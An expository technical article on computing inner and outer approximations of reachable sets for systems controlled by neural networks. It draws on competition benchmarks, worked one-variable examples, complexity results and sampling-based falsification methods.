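# Inner approximations of the reachable sets of systems controlled by neural networks

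## What a bound from inside and a bound from outside each prove

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the state of a physical system and sets the system's input. In a car, it might read the speed and the distance to the vehicle in front, and return an acceleration command. The physical system is called the *plant*, and engineers describe it with differential equations or, in discrete time, difference equations. The plant and network together form a *closed loop* because the network's output changes the state that the network reads next.

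Reachability analysis is the study of which states a closed-loop system can reach from a set of initial states. For most systems of interest, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. Instead, people compute a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state (an *outer approximation*) or, much less often, a set guaranteed to contain only reachable states (an *inner approximation*). It is easy to draw a conclusion from one that only the other supports.

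### A cruise controller as a closed loop

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. One of its benchmarks is an adaptive cruise controller. Two cars drive one behind the other, and each has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a that obey

x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

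where c is the acceleration command. The lead car brakes with c = −2. In the car behind, a network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses c from the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance ahead and the relative speed. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the follower at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. Both accelerations start at zero. These ranges make up the initial set X₀, and they put the starting distance anywhere from 79 to 100. The requirement is that for 5 seconds the distance never drops below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, which comes to about 52 at the start.

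The network does not act continuously. It reads the state every 0.1 seconds and its output stays constant until the next reading, an arrangement called *sampled-and-held control*. Write π(x) for the network's output at state x, and φ(x, u) for the state that the plant reaches one control period after x under the constant input u. One period of the closed loop is then the map

g(x) = φ(x, π(x)),

and k periods are g applied k times in a row. Call that map F. For the cruise controller at 5 seconds, k is 50. F sends each initial state to exactly one later state, at least as long as the plant suffers no disturbances, which later sections admit.

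Holding the control input constant between updates is part of the system and can change whether it meets its specification. On another benchmark, an inverted pendulum, the specification requires the angle to lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. Three tools kept the benchmark's control period of 0.05 seconds and proved that the system meets this requirement. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, and with continuous feedback a run from the upper corner of the initial set fails to enter the permitted range in time. The results are consistent because the tools analysed two different maps F.

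### Reachable sets and their two bounds

The *reachable set* at a given time is the image of the initial set,

F(X₀) = { F(x) : x ∈ X₀ }.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, compute the reachable set step by step, applying g to the whole of X₀ and then to each resulting set. A safety requirement usually covers a stretch of time, so a proof needs the union of the reachable sets at every moment in that stretch, including moments between readings. This union is called a reachable tube or flowpipe. For simplicity, the discussion below considers a single time.

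The *backward reachable set* of a target T collects the starts that end up there:

F⁻¹(T) = { x : F(x) ∈ T }.

F need not have an inverse. If several starting states lead to the same state in T, F⁻¹(T) contains all of them. Everett and colleagues point out that in classical systems, forward and backward analysis differ only by a change of variables. This does not generally hold with a network controller, because its weight matrices and activation functions are generally not invertible. Some of the control literature also uses "backward reachable" for states from which *some* input would bring the plant to the target. Here the network determines the input, so the term covers only states from which the network's own inputs bring the plant to the target.

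An inner approximation I and an outer approximation O of the reachable set satisfy I ⊆ F(X₀) ⊆ O. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, spell out the two inclusions as statements about individual states:

- outer: for every x in X₀ there is a z in O with F(x) = z;
- inner: for every z in I there is an x in X₀ with F(x) = z.

An outer approximation only has to be large enough to contain the states reached from every start, while every point of an inner approximation must be reached from some actual start, which makes the inner one harder to compute. The same definitions apply to backward sets. An inner approximation of F⁻¹(T) contains only states that arrive in T, and an outer approximation contains every state that does and perhaps others.

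### What follows from each

Let U be the unsafe states, G the goal and K any region of interest.

| Computed set | What the computation finds | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Forward outer set | It has no state in common with U | Safety: no start in X₀ leads to U |
| Forward inner set | It has a state in common with U | A violation: some start in X₀ leads to U |
| Forward inner set | It contains all of K | The loop reaches every state in K |
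| Backward outer set of U | It has no state in common with X₀ | Safety: no start in X₀ leads to U |
| Backward inner set of G | It contains all of X₀ | Every start in X₀ arrives in G |

Each row follows from one line of set algebra. If O contains F(X₀) and shares no state with U, then F(X₀) shares no state with U either. If I lies inside F(X₀) and shares a state with U, then the loop reaches that unsafe state from at least one initial state in X₀, but this argument does not show which one.

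Goubault and Putot try the forward rows on small systems without neural networks. One is a car steered towards a reference position, whose start and controller gains are known only to lie in given ranges. Their outer set never meets x ≥ 1, so no combination of start and gains takes the car that far. Their inner set meets x ≥ 0.95 within 4 seconds, so some combination is certain to bring the car within 0.05 of its target. If x ≥ 0.95 were forbidden, this would prove failure. Their example for the third row is a cannon shooting over a wall. The outer tube stays clear of the wall, and the inner tube contains the whole target region behind it, so shots can hit every point there. They call this the sweep-avoid property. An outer set alone could not prove it, however tight, because it can include points that the system never reaches.

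The last two rows need opposite bounds, because a state wrongly included in a backward set of U only causes a false alarm, while one wrongly included in a backward set of G would count as a success when it isn't one. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore compute both kinds of bound in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* and combine them with forward analysis.

The backward outer set in the fourth row can prove safety in some cases where the forward outer set in the first row does not. Suppose a network steers a vehicle to the left of an obstacle from some starts and to the right from others. A convex forward outer set that covers both branches also covers the obstacle between them, so the forward proof fails even though no run collides. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a collision-avoidance example of this general kind.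 Forward analysis fails there, but backward analysis succeeds because the vehicle starts outside the obstacle's backward outer set, which guarantees that it avoids the obstacle.

"Inner approximation" has two meanings here. Every point in a forward inner approximation can be reached from some start, while every point in a backward one leads to the goal. A forward outer approximation can certify a backward inner approximation, but not a forward one. For a candidate set of starts S, if an outer approximation of F(S) lies inside the goal set G, then every state in S reaches G, so S is a backward inner approximation of G.

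### An outer set that touches the unsafe states

When an outer set overlaps U, the overlap may contain states that the loop actually reaches, or it may be entirely due to over-approximation. The outer set alone is not enough to determine which. Goubault and Putot give this as a reason to compute inner sets, because after a failed proof someone has to find out whether the alarm was false.

In one competition benchmark, a quadrotor must climb to a set altitude and stay there. The tool JuliaReach returned "unknown" because its set was too loose for a proof, although simulations looked correct. Two other tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved the same requirement, so the "unknown" came from the looseness of JuliaReach's set. CROWN-Reach had to cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and compute for nearly an hour. On a double pendulum benchmark, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach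 proved the requirement. A spacecraft docking benchmark is still unresolved. CORA's simulations stay stable while its reachable set grows uncontrollably over time, and JuliaReach has a proof only for starting velocities within half the intended range. The controller seems likely to meet the requirement, but no outer set has yet proved this for the full range.

An inner set is inconclusive in the opposite case, when it misses U, because the loop may still reach U outside that set. With both bounds, there are three possible outcomes. If the outer set misses U, the loop is safe. If the inner set meets U, the loop is unsafe. If U meets only the region between the two, the bounds don't determine whether the loop is safe.

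The size of that region measures how loose the bounds are. Since the true set lies between I and O, neither bound can be off by more than the distance between them. Goubault and Putot use the product a·b as a small test, with a between 3 and 5 and b between 1 and 3. The exact range is [3, 15]. Their inner bound is [4, 12], and the standard outer bound from the same slope information works out at [0, 16]. The gap is 4 at each end. The outer bound accounts for 3 of it at the lower end, and the inner bound accounts for 3 of it at the upper end. A user who doesn't know the exact range sees only the total gap, which limits the error of each bound but doesn't show how much each contributes. A growing gap is still a useful warning, and Goubault and Putot suggest responding to it by switching to smaller time steps or a higher-order approximation of the plant.

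### Zonotopes and relaxations

To push sets through a loop, a program needs a compact way to store them. Boxes are the simplest choice, and Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use them because they are cheap. A box forgets how its coordinates depend on one another, however. A *zonotope* keeps part of that information. It is a centre plus a sum of line segments, called generators, each of which a coefficient between −1 and 1 scales. Here is one in two dimensions:

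Z = { (1, 2) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 1) + α₃(0, 1) : −1 ≤ α₁, α₂, α₃ ≤ 1 }.

This is a hexagon with corners (−2, 0), (2, 0), (4, 2), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (−2, 2), symmetric about (1, 2). Because the coefficient α₂ moves both coordinates at once, the hexagon lacks two corners of the surrounding box. Its area is 20, and the box's is 24. Zonotopes suit this work because the image of a zonotope under a linear map is exactly a zonotope, found by multiplying the centre and every generator by the matrix. A constant shift moves only the centre. JuliaReach carries zonotopes through the network, and CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.

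The bends in a network's activation functions break this exactness, so a program handles them with a *relaxation*, a simpler description that allows every true behaviour and some false ones. Take the ReLU function, max(0, z), with z known to lie between −1 and 3. Its graph has a corner at zero and lies between the line 0 and the line ¾(z + 1), which joins the graph's two endpoints. A program can replace the function with the triangle between the graph and the upper line, or with the whole region between the two straight lines. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but either relaxation also allows any value up to 0.75. Everett and colleagues use such bounds to enclose a whole network between two affine functions of its input over a given range of inputs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that relaxations of this type are exact at the affine layers and lose precision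 only at the nonlinear ones.

From there an outer set of the closed loop follows almost directly. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) writes it as a polytope, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, and repeats the calculation for later steps. All the steps can also be treated as one long computation, and the choice between the two methods trades running time against tightness. To join the network to the plant, Everett and colleagues keep the affine link between state and command. They reject the option of finding the largest and smallest commands the network ever gives and applying both at every state. They consider it far too loose, since the network would rarely give both extremes at one state.

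A relaxation adds false behaviours, so the set it produces may contain states that no run visits. By itself, it therefore yields a forward outer set, never an inner one. Most tools for neural loops compute such outer sets, including all four entrants in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe. Those entrants show violations using individual simulated runs, which CORA and JuliaReach then enclose rigorously.

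## A one-variable controller worked by hand: why the inner bound is harder

The outer claim is that F(x) lies in O for every start x in X₀. The inner claim is that for every y in I there exists a start x in X₀ with F(x) = y. A single run that ends outside O refutes the outer claim, but refuting the inner claim requires finding a state y in I and proving that no start in X₀ leads to it.

A relaxation can't guarantee the extra "there exists" in the inner claim. The relaxed loop can move from x to any state in a set R(x) that contains F(x). If R(x) lies in O for every start x, then so does F(x), and the outer claim holds. But R(x) may also contain a state y that the original loop doesn't reach from any start. A tighter relaxation adds fewer such states, but the inner claim is false if even one lies in I.

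### The loop and its exact range

A loop with one state variable is small enough to check on a pocket calculator. Let the plant add the command to the state, x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the state one control period later. Let the network be a single neuron with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and let its output be u = −2 tanh(x). The closed loop is then

F(x) = x − 2 tanh(x),

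with the initial set X₀ = [−1, 1].

The slope of F is 2 tanh²(x) − 1. It equals −1 at x = 0, reaches zero at x = ±0.881, where tanh²(x) = ½, and rises to 0.16 at x = ±1. As x increases from −1, F(x) rises from 0.523 to 0.533 at x = −0.881, falls to −0.533 at x = 0.881, and rises again to −0.523 at x = 1. The exact reachable set is therefore about [−0.533, 0.533]. Both extremes come from starting points inside the interval, so simulating only the two end points would miss them.

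Plain interval arithmetic replaces each x by the whole interval and gives [−1, 1] − 2·[−0.762, 0.762], or about [−2.52, 2.52]. This is almost five times too wide because the two occurrences of x are treated as independent, so the first can be 1 while the second is −1. A relaxation gives a tighter bound because it keeps the link between state and command. On [−1, 1], tanh(x) is within 0.0818 of the line 0.7616x. The next state is therefore within 0.1635 of −0.5232x, which gives the outer set [−0.687, 0.687].

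Both outer sets are sound, but both contain the state 0.6, which the loop cannot reach. At x = −1, the relaxation allows the neuron to return any value between −0.843 and −0.680, and a value of −0.8 takes the relaxed loop to 0.6. The real neuron returns −0.762, which takes the real loop to 0.523. If 0.6 were an unsafe state, anyone who treated the relaxed set as an inner approximation would report a violation that cannot happen.

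### An inner bound from the slope

To get an inner set, one can ask how far F is certain to move. Suppose the slope keeps one sign on the interval from c − r to c + r and its absolute value is at least m there. Going from c to either end changes F by at least m·r, upwards at one end and downwards at the other. F is continuous, so it takes every value in between, and the loop reaches all of

[F(c) − m·r, F(c) + m·r].

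Goubault and Putot work this out for x² − x on [2, 3]. The slope there lies between 3 and 5, and the value at the centre is 3.75, so the inner set is 3.75 ± 1.5, or [2.25, 5.25]. The exact range is [2, 6]. In *RINO*, they build inner sets for neural-network control loops from a general form of this bound.

The inner bound fails on the tanh loop with the full initial set. The slope ranges from −1 to 0.16, which includes zero, so m is zero and the inner set shrinks to the single point F(0) = 0. The outer bound uses the largest absolute slope in that range, 1, and gives [−1, 1], which is loose but still usable.

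Keeping only the half of the starts in [−0.5, 0.5] helps. The absolute slope there is at least 0.573, so the loop reaches every point in [−0.286, 0.286]. Those starts all belong to X₀, so this interval is also an inner set for X₀.

| Starts used | Smallest absolute slope | Inner set from the slope | Exact range for these starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.25, 0.25] | 0.880 | [−0.220, 0.220] | [−0.240, 0.240] |
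| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.573 | [−0.286, 0.286] | [−0.424, 0.424] |
| [−0.75, 0.75] | 0.193 | [−0.145, 0.145] | [−0.520, 0.520] |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | the point 0 | [−0.533, 0.533] |

As the set of starts widens, the exact range grows, but the inner set grows at first and then shrinks. Among sets of starts centred on 0, the best choice is close to [−0.456, 0.456], which gives an inner set of about [−0.290, 0.290]. An outer computation can't use a smaller set of starts in this way, because any start left out could be the one whose run fails.

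An inner computation can also use several groups of starts and take the union of the results. For the starts in [0, 0.5], centred at 0.25, the bound runs from −0.383 to −0.097. Together with its mirror image and the set computed from the starts in [−0.5, 0.5], this certifies [−0.383, 0.383]. The starts in [0.5, 0.8] add only the strip from −0.511 to −0.476. The loop does reach the states between −0.476 and −0.383, but none of these bounds proves it, so the union has a gap. The pieces of an outer set can overlap without harm, but the pieces of an inner set have to meet to cover a whole region.

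### What continuity adds

In one dimension, two runs give an inner bound without using slopes. The run from −1 ends at 0.523 and the run from 1 ends at −0.523. Because F is continuous, it takes every value between them, so every point in [−0.523, 0.523] is reachable. This interval falls short of the exact range by only 0.01 at each end.

Continuity can even get an inner set out of the relaxation. F(x) equals −0.5232x plus an error e(x), which varies continuously with x and never exceeds 0.1635 in size. A start x leads to y exactly when

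x = (e(x) − y) / 0.5232.

If y lies within ±0.359, the right-hand side is a continuous map of [−1, 1] into itself, so it has at least one fixed point. That point is an initial state that leads to y. The relaxation alone could not prove this, because it only bounds the error, and a discontinuous network whose output skips y could satisfy the same bound. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several dimensions, provided that the linear part is invertible and large enough relative to the error.

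The two-run shortcut does not carry over to several dimensions. Let a map send (r, θ) to the point at distance r from the origin in direction θ, with r between 1 and 2 and θ going once round the circle. The reachable set is a ring that surrounds the origin but does not contain it. Working coordinate by coordinate does not help either. The map (a, b) ↦ (a, a) on the square [−1, 1]² covers all of [−1, 1] in each coordinate, but it reaches only the diagonal of the square. An inner set in several dimensions has to account for all coordinates at once. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) gives inner bounds for vector-valued functions and applies them to discrete-time reachability.

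### Folding, flattening and empty sets

The loop x⁺ = x + u has zero slope at ±0.881 because it folds there, where the change in the network's output u cancels the change in x. The starting states 0.766 and 1 both lead to about −0.523, so the loop has no inverse on X₀. A noninvertible network is not enough to cause a fold. If the network's output were constant, the network would have no inverse, but the loop would shift every state by the same amount and remain invertible.

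Whether that happens depends on the strength of the controller. With u = −k tanh(x), the slope is 1 − k at 0 and 1 − 0.42k at ±1. For k below 1, the slope is positive throughout [−1, 1]. With k = 0.5, it is at least 0.5, and the slope bound gives [−0.5, 0.5], while the exact range is about [−0.619, 0.619]. For k between 1 and about 2.38, the slope changes sign inside [−1, 1], which creates a fold. Above 2.38, the slope is negative throughout, the controller overshoots from every start other than 0, and the bound works again. Methods that follow the boundary of the initial set avoid much of the difficulty, but only when the loop is invertible.

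Controllers also flatten the reachable set, usually by design. A good controller brings trajectories from different starting states together, so the reachable set narrows over time, often much faster in some directions than in others. Suppose the closed loop shrinks the set by a factor of 0.8 in one direction every control period and leaves its width in another direction unchanged. After 50 periods (the length of the cruise control benchmark), a set that began one unit wide is about 0.000014 wide in the first direction. An outer approximation that extends 0.0001 past each side is still very tight, but an inner approximation that has to pull in each side by 0.0001 is empty, because the set is narrower than the required margin.

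The reachable set can also have zero area. Suppose a vehicle has position p and velocity v, with p⁺ = p + v, and the network sets v⁺ from p. If every ReLU neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero throughout the current set, v⁺ is constant and all next states lie on one line. No set of positive area fits inside the reachable set then, so a method that looks for a full-dimensional box or zonotope inside it must fail.

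Computing one control period at a time adds another difficulty. Each inner set has to be computed from states already proved reachable, so if it is empty at one step, it is empty at every later one. Similarly, if it is a single point, every later inner set contains at most one point. On the tanh loop with X₀ = [−1, 1], the slope bound gives only 0 after one period, and since F(0) = 0, it gives only 0 after every later period. Starting from [−0.5, 0.5] instead, it gives about ±0.286 after one period and ±0.241 after two, while the exact set for all of X₀ after two periods is about ±0.442. An outer set that is too wide after one period can still narrow in the next. The relaxation gives ±0.687 after the first period, and relaxing tanh again on that narrower interval gives ±0.571 after the second, because the loop is contracting.

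Disturbances add another "for all" in front of the inner claim, since the state must be reachable whatever the disturbance does. Goubault and Putot illustrate this with the product a·b, where b is free to choose between 1 and 3 and a is now a disturbance between 3 and 5. If b can be chosen to suit a, the values that can be reached for every a are exactly [5, 9]. The slope bound starts from 8, the value at the centre. Choosing b can always move the product by at least 3 in either direction, but the disturbance can move it back by as much as 3. The bound therefore certifies only the value 8, even though neither slope's range includes zero.

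### Why the backward question is easier

A set B is a backward inner approximation for a goal G if F(x) lies in G for all x in B. Like the outer claim, this condition has no "there exists" to settle, so a forward outer bound is enough to certify B. The unreachable states that a relaxation adds can make the check fail for a valid B, but they cannot make it pass for an invalid one.

Let the goal be G = [−0.7, 0.7] and the set of starting states be B = [−1, 1]. The relaxed set [−0.687, 0.687] lies inside G, so every state that starts in B is in G after one period. This holds even though the loop never reaches 0.6. The same check fails for the smaller goal [−0.6, 0.6], although the exact range lies inside it. Splitting B into four intervals of length 0.5 and relaxing tanh separately on each tightens the outer bound to about ±0.570, and the check then succeeds.

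A program can also compute which states pass the test, instead of testing a given B. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) define both backward bounds this way for linear and nonlinear plants in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. A state belongs to the inner set if all its successors in the relaxed loop lie in the target, and to the outer set if at least one does. On the tanh loop with G = [−0.6, 0.6] and the uncut relaxation, all successors of x lie in G when 0.5232·|x| + 0.1635 is at most 0.6, so the inner set is about [−0.834, 0.834]. The outer set requires only one successor in G, so the relaxation error can help a state qualify, and every state in [−1, 1] does. In this case the outer set happens to be exact on [−1, 1], while the inner set leaves out the states near −1 and 1.

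Folding is not a problem here, because two starts that lead to the same state in G both belong in B, and the check doesn't have to recover either start from that state. Running the network in reverse would be much worse, because a set pushed backwards through it can become infinitely large. Rober and colleagues give the example of a ReLU neuron with output 0, which could have come from any input at or below zero. Their method, like the check of B, only runs the network forwards.

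Everett and colleagues had already given an algorithm for backward inner sets for loops with a linear plant, so in this case the inner method came before the outer one, which is unusual. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* points out that this algorithm cannot produce the backward outer sets that collision avoidance needs, because its closed formula depends on the "for all" condition.

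B can pass the check and still be too small to be useful. A tiny B around one successful start may pass, and the empty set always passes. The remaining work is to find a B that is large enough, and a bad guess wastes only computing time.

### How hard the exact questions are

Complexity theory gives some idea of how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. The theorems below are worst-case results, and most concern a ReLU network without a plant.

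The simplest question is whether a network can produce a given output at all. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) consider networks with piecewise linear activation functions and use linear inequalities to describe the allowed inputs and outputs. They prove that deciding whether some allowed input gives an allowed output is NP-complete. A "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general, and such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. The certificate lists which linear piece of its activation function each neuron uses. Once those pieces are fixed, checking the certificate only requires solving a linear program.

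Sälzer and Lange prove hardness by encoding logical formulas as networks. On [0, 1], the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller everywhere else, so a condition on the output can force every input to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Their proof repairs an earlier one by other researchers, which used a component that also accepted other inputs. The result holds even when the network has one hidden layer and one output, and the output must equal one exact value. So if a plant takes the network's output as its next state, deciding whether the loop reaches a particular state in one period is already NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

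This is the "there exists" part of the inner claim, for a single y. It is no harder than the exact outer question, because "no start leads to U" is its negation. The two can differ in difficulty only when the question covers all y.

A network is surjective if it can produce every possible output, which is the inner claim with all inputs as starts and the whole output space as I. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The additional "for all" adds no difficulty here because two inputs are enough, just as two runs were enough on the tanh loop. They show that the biases can be ignored, and without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. It is therefore enough to find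 one input with a positive output and one with a negative output, and continuity gives the values in between. For two or more outputs they leave the question open, but they suspect that it is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of problems of the form "for all … there exists …" that most researchers believe to be harder than NP.

Froese and colleagues, who also study folds, prove that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same output, is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP have short certificates for "no" answers. For a layer with d input variables, their algorithm takes time proportional to (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the problem size, so the test is feasible when d is small.

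Their surjectivity problem is also equivalent to a question about zonotopes. If the neurons are split by the sign of their output weights, the input weights of each group generate a zonotope. The network has a positive output for some input exactly when the positive group's zonotope does not fit inside the negative group's. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-hard, a result they credit to Kulmburg and Althoff. This hardness affects inner approximations even without a network. A linear loop maps a zonotope of starting states to another zonotope, which can be computed exactly, but checking that a candidate zonotope fits inside it is still hard in high dimensions.

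Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) ask in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* whether these problems are easy in low dimensions. For zonotope containment and surjectivity, the dimension appears in the exponent of the running time. Under a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas, no algorithm does essentially better than going through all the regions on which the network is linear. Depth also affects the difficulty. With no limit on the number of layers, checking surjectivity takes polynomial time for a network with one input but is NP-hard with two.

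*Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) shows that testing whether a polynomial map is surjective is complete for the class of statements "for all real x there exists a real y such that …", even when the polynomials have degree at most 8. Checking an outer bound means testing whether one set described by polynomial equations and inequalities lies inside another, which is complete for the class that needs only "for all". Testing surjectivity therefore requires the extra quantifier, unless the two classes are equal.

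## Simulation and sampling: what a finite number of trajectories can show

The obvious way to find out where a loop can go is to simulate it from a few thousand starting states in X₀ and plot the end states. For the tanh loop F(x) = x − 2 tanh(x), a thousand evenly spaced starts are enough for the end states to look like a solid bar from −0.533 to 0.533, and this doesn't require bounding a slope. Simulation also works when the network is very large or the plant is a black box.

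### What one run proves

If a run ends at z, the loop can reach z, because an inner claim requires only that some initial state leads to z, and the run starts from one. If z is in the unsafe set U, the loop is unsafe.

A simulator computes z only approximately, though, because it rounds numbers and replaces the differential equation with small steps. A run that appears to end just inside U might end just outside it. To rule this out, one can compute an outer approximation with the single state x as its initial set. If that approximation lies entirely in U, so does the true end state. Suppose states above 0.52 are unsafe for the tanh loop. Since tanh(1) lies between 0.7615 and 0.7616, the run from −1 ends between 0.5230 and 0.5232, which proves that the loop can reach an unsafe state.

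An outer set for all of X₀ rarely lies in U. The enclosure of a single run is often small enough to do so, because it only has to cover numerical error, not a range of initial states. CORA and JuliaReach confirm violations this way in the ARCH competition.

### Falsifying an airplane controller

*Falsification* means showing that a requirement fails, usually by producing a run that breaks it. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues ran one sampler on 12 problems from the competition's 2025 suite and marked the requirements as failing in four of them.

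One of the four systems is an airplane with 12 state variables. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 neurons sets three forces and three moments. Three velocities and three orientation angles start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other six variables start at 0. For 2 seconds, the three angles and one position coordinate must stay between −1 and 1. An angle can start at 1, the upper limit, so any increase breaks the requirement. The sampler draws initial states from the initial set, simulates the system from each one and checks every step. A single run that leaves the permitted range is enough to show that the system violates the requirement.

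Outer sets were much less useful on this problem. Akinwande and colleagues' own tool, CLIPPER, took 14.6 seconds to compute one and immrax took 61.1, while CORA and CROWN-Reach failed to produce a usable set. CORA normally simulates trajectories from random starting points before it splits the initial set, and it can stop as soon as one trajectory fails. CROWN-Reach also has a sampling-based falsifier. The team bypassed both of these steps because they wanted to time the set computations.

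A simulated run that violates a requirement disproves it only for the map used in the simulation. All 12 problems here are discrete-time versions of continuous ones, made with Euler steps x⁺ = x + δx′, and this change can affect whether a requirement holds. Three tools in the 2026 competition proved the inverted pendulum's requirement for the continuous plant, but the same requirement fails in the Euler version. This is probably because Euler's method delays the effect of acceleration on the angle. From rest, a constant angular acceleration a changes the true angle by 0.125a in 0.5 seconds. Ten Euler steps of 0.05 seconds change it by only 0.1125a, because each step uses the velocity from the start of the step. The controller has just 0.5 seconds to bring the angle from as much as 1.175 to below 1, so a 10% shortfall could be enough to violate the requirement.

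The other two failures come from the same system, a cart stabilised by a rotating actuator, run with two different networks. The cart's position p and velocity v obey p′ = v and v′ = −p + 0.1 sin θ, where θ is the actuator's angle. In the true plant, the distance of (p, v) from the origin changes by at most 0.1 per second. An Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies this distance by 1.118, and the actuator can then reduce it by at most 0.05. Every point of the goal lies within 0.93 of the origin, but after one Euler step every run is at least 0.96 away, and the distance grows with each later step. No network could reach the goal in the Euler simulation, so these two failures are not evidence against either controller.

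### The space between the samples

Even very dense samples don't prove that the loop reaches the states between them. Continuity guarantees this in one dimension but not in the plane, as the ring around the origin showed. It can also fail for a loop with a ReLU network. Suppose the network computes |p| as ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p), and the plant keeps p and sets v⁺ = |p|. Runs that start with p between −1 and 1 end on a V-shaped curve, so the reachable set has zero area. The runs from p = −1, 0 and 1 end at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The *convex hull* of these three points, the smallest convex set that contains them, is a triangle of area 1. It contains the state (0, 0.5), which no run reaches.

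Taking more samples does not fix this. For the ring between the circles of radius 1 and 2, the convex hull of the samples grows towards the whole disc of radius 2, and the hole makes up a quarter of that disc's area.

The hull of the samples always lies inside the hull of the reachable set, but it is guaranteed to be an inner approximation of the reachable set itself only when that set is convex. Lew and Pavone (2020) point out in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* that their sampled hulls can be used for falsification when the reachable set is convex. Their examples of this case are time-varying linear systems with polytopic uncertainty and certain network architectures. A network controller with bends generally does not preserve convexity, as the V shows.

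A *Lipschitz constant* of F is a number L such that the distance between two end states is at most L times the distance between their starts. It helps only with outer sets. If every start lies within δ of a sampled one, then every reachable state lies within Lδ of a sampled end state, so padding the sampled end states by Lδ gives an outer set. An inner set needs a lower bound on the distance between end states relative to the distance between their starts, such as the smallest absolute slope for the tanh loop.

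### Hulls of random samples

Lew and Pavone aim for the hull of the reachable set and accept that it may contain unreached states. Their algorithm, randUP, draws M starts at random, together with any disturbances and unknown parameters. It simulates each draw and takes the convex hull of the resulting states at every time step. A different draw gives a different hull, so they treat the hull as a random set. They prove that, with probability one, it converges to the hull of the reachable set as M grows. The proof requires

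- continuous dynamics,
- closed and bounded sets of starts, disturbances and parameters,
- independent draws,
- a positive chance of landing in every open region that overlaps the reachable set.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a user can't tell from it how many runs are enough.

Most new runs end inside the current hull and add nothing to it. Lew and Pavone therefore add an adversarial search, robUP!, adapted from methods for finding inputs that fool image classifiers. It finds the centre of the sampled states and moves each initial state in the direction that pushes its later states away from that centre. It measures distance relative to the samples' spread in each direction. The algorithm projects any initial state that leaves X₀ back into the set, then simulates the new runs and adds their states to the sample. Every added state comes from an actual run, so it is reachable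 even if the search misses more extreme states.

The comparison of robUP! with randUP used a network that had learned to imitate a plant, not a network controller. Because the plant was linear and the network's error was below 10⁻⁷, the true volumes could be computed for comparison. Over 100 combinations of initial set and control sequence, robUP! consistently covered more of the true volume than randUP, though coverage still fell over the 10-step horizon.

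Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, supply an error bound for a finite number of runs. They pad the sampled hull by a distance ε on all sides. Cover the boundary of X₀ with D small balls of radius ε/(2L), and suppose each draw has a chance of at least Λ of landing in any given ball. A ball stays empty after M draws with probability at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ, so the chance that at least one stays empty is at most

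D · (1 − Λ)ᴹ.

If none is empty, every initial state on the boundary is within ε/L of a sampled one, and its end state is within ε of a sampled end state. The padded hull then contains the reachable set, and the unpadded hull is within ε of the true hull.

If a rectangle has a perimeter of 2, and L = 1 and ε = 0.02, then a hundred balls of radius 0.01 cover its boundary, and a uniform draw from the boundary lands in any given ball with probability 0.01. With 1,400 draws, the bound is 100 · 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.00008. This agrees with the figure Lew and colleagues give for their neural loop, where 1,400 boundary samples make the padded set an outer approximation with probability at least 0.9999.

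The argument also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of X₀, which folds can make false. On the tanh loop, the extremes come from starting points inside X₀, so sampling the boundary and padding by 0.005 would give [−0.528, 0.528], which is too small however many samples one draws.

The neural loop in their test has a linear plant with two state variables and a ReLU controller with two layers of five neurons. They compared their method with ReachLP, the outer method of Everett and colleagues, using a million simulated runs as the reference. ReachLP's sets became looser over nine steps, even after it split the initial set into 16 pieces. The sampled hulls stayed close to the reference and took much less time to compute than ReachLP's sets. However, the sampling guarantee holds with high probability and depends on knowing L, while ReachLP's guarantee is certain.

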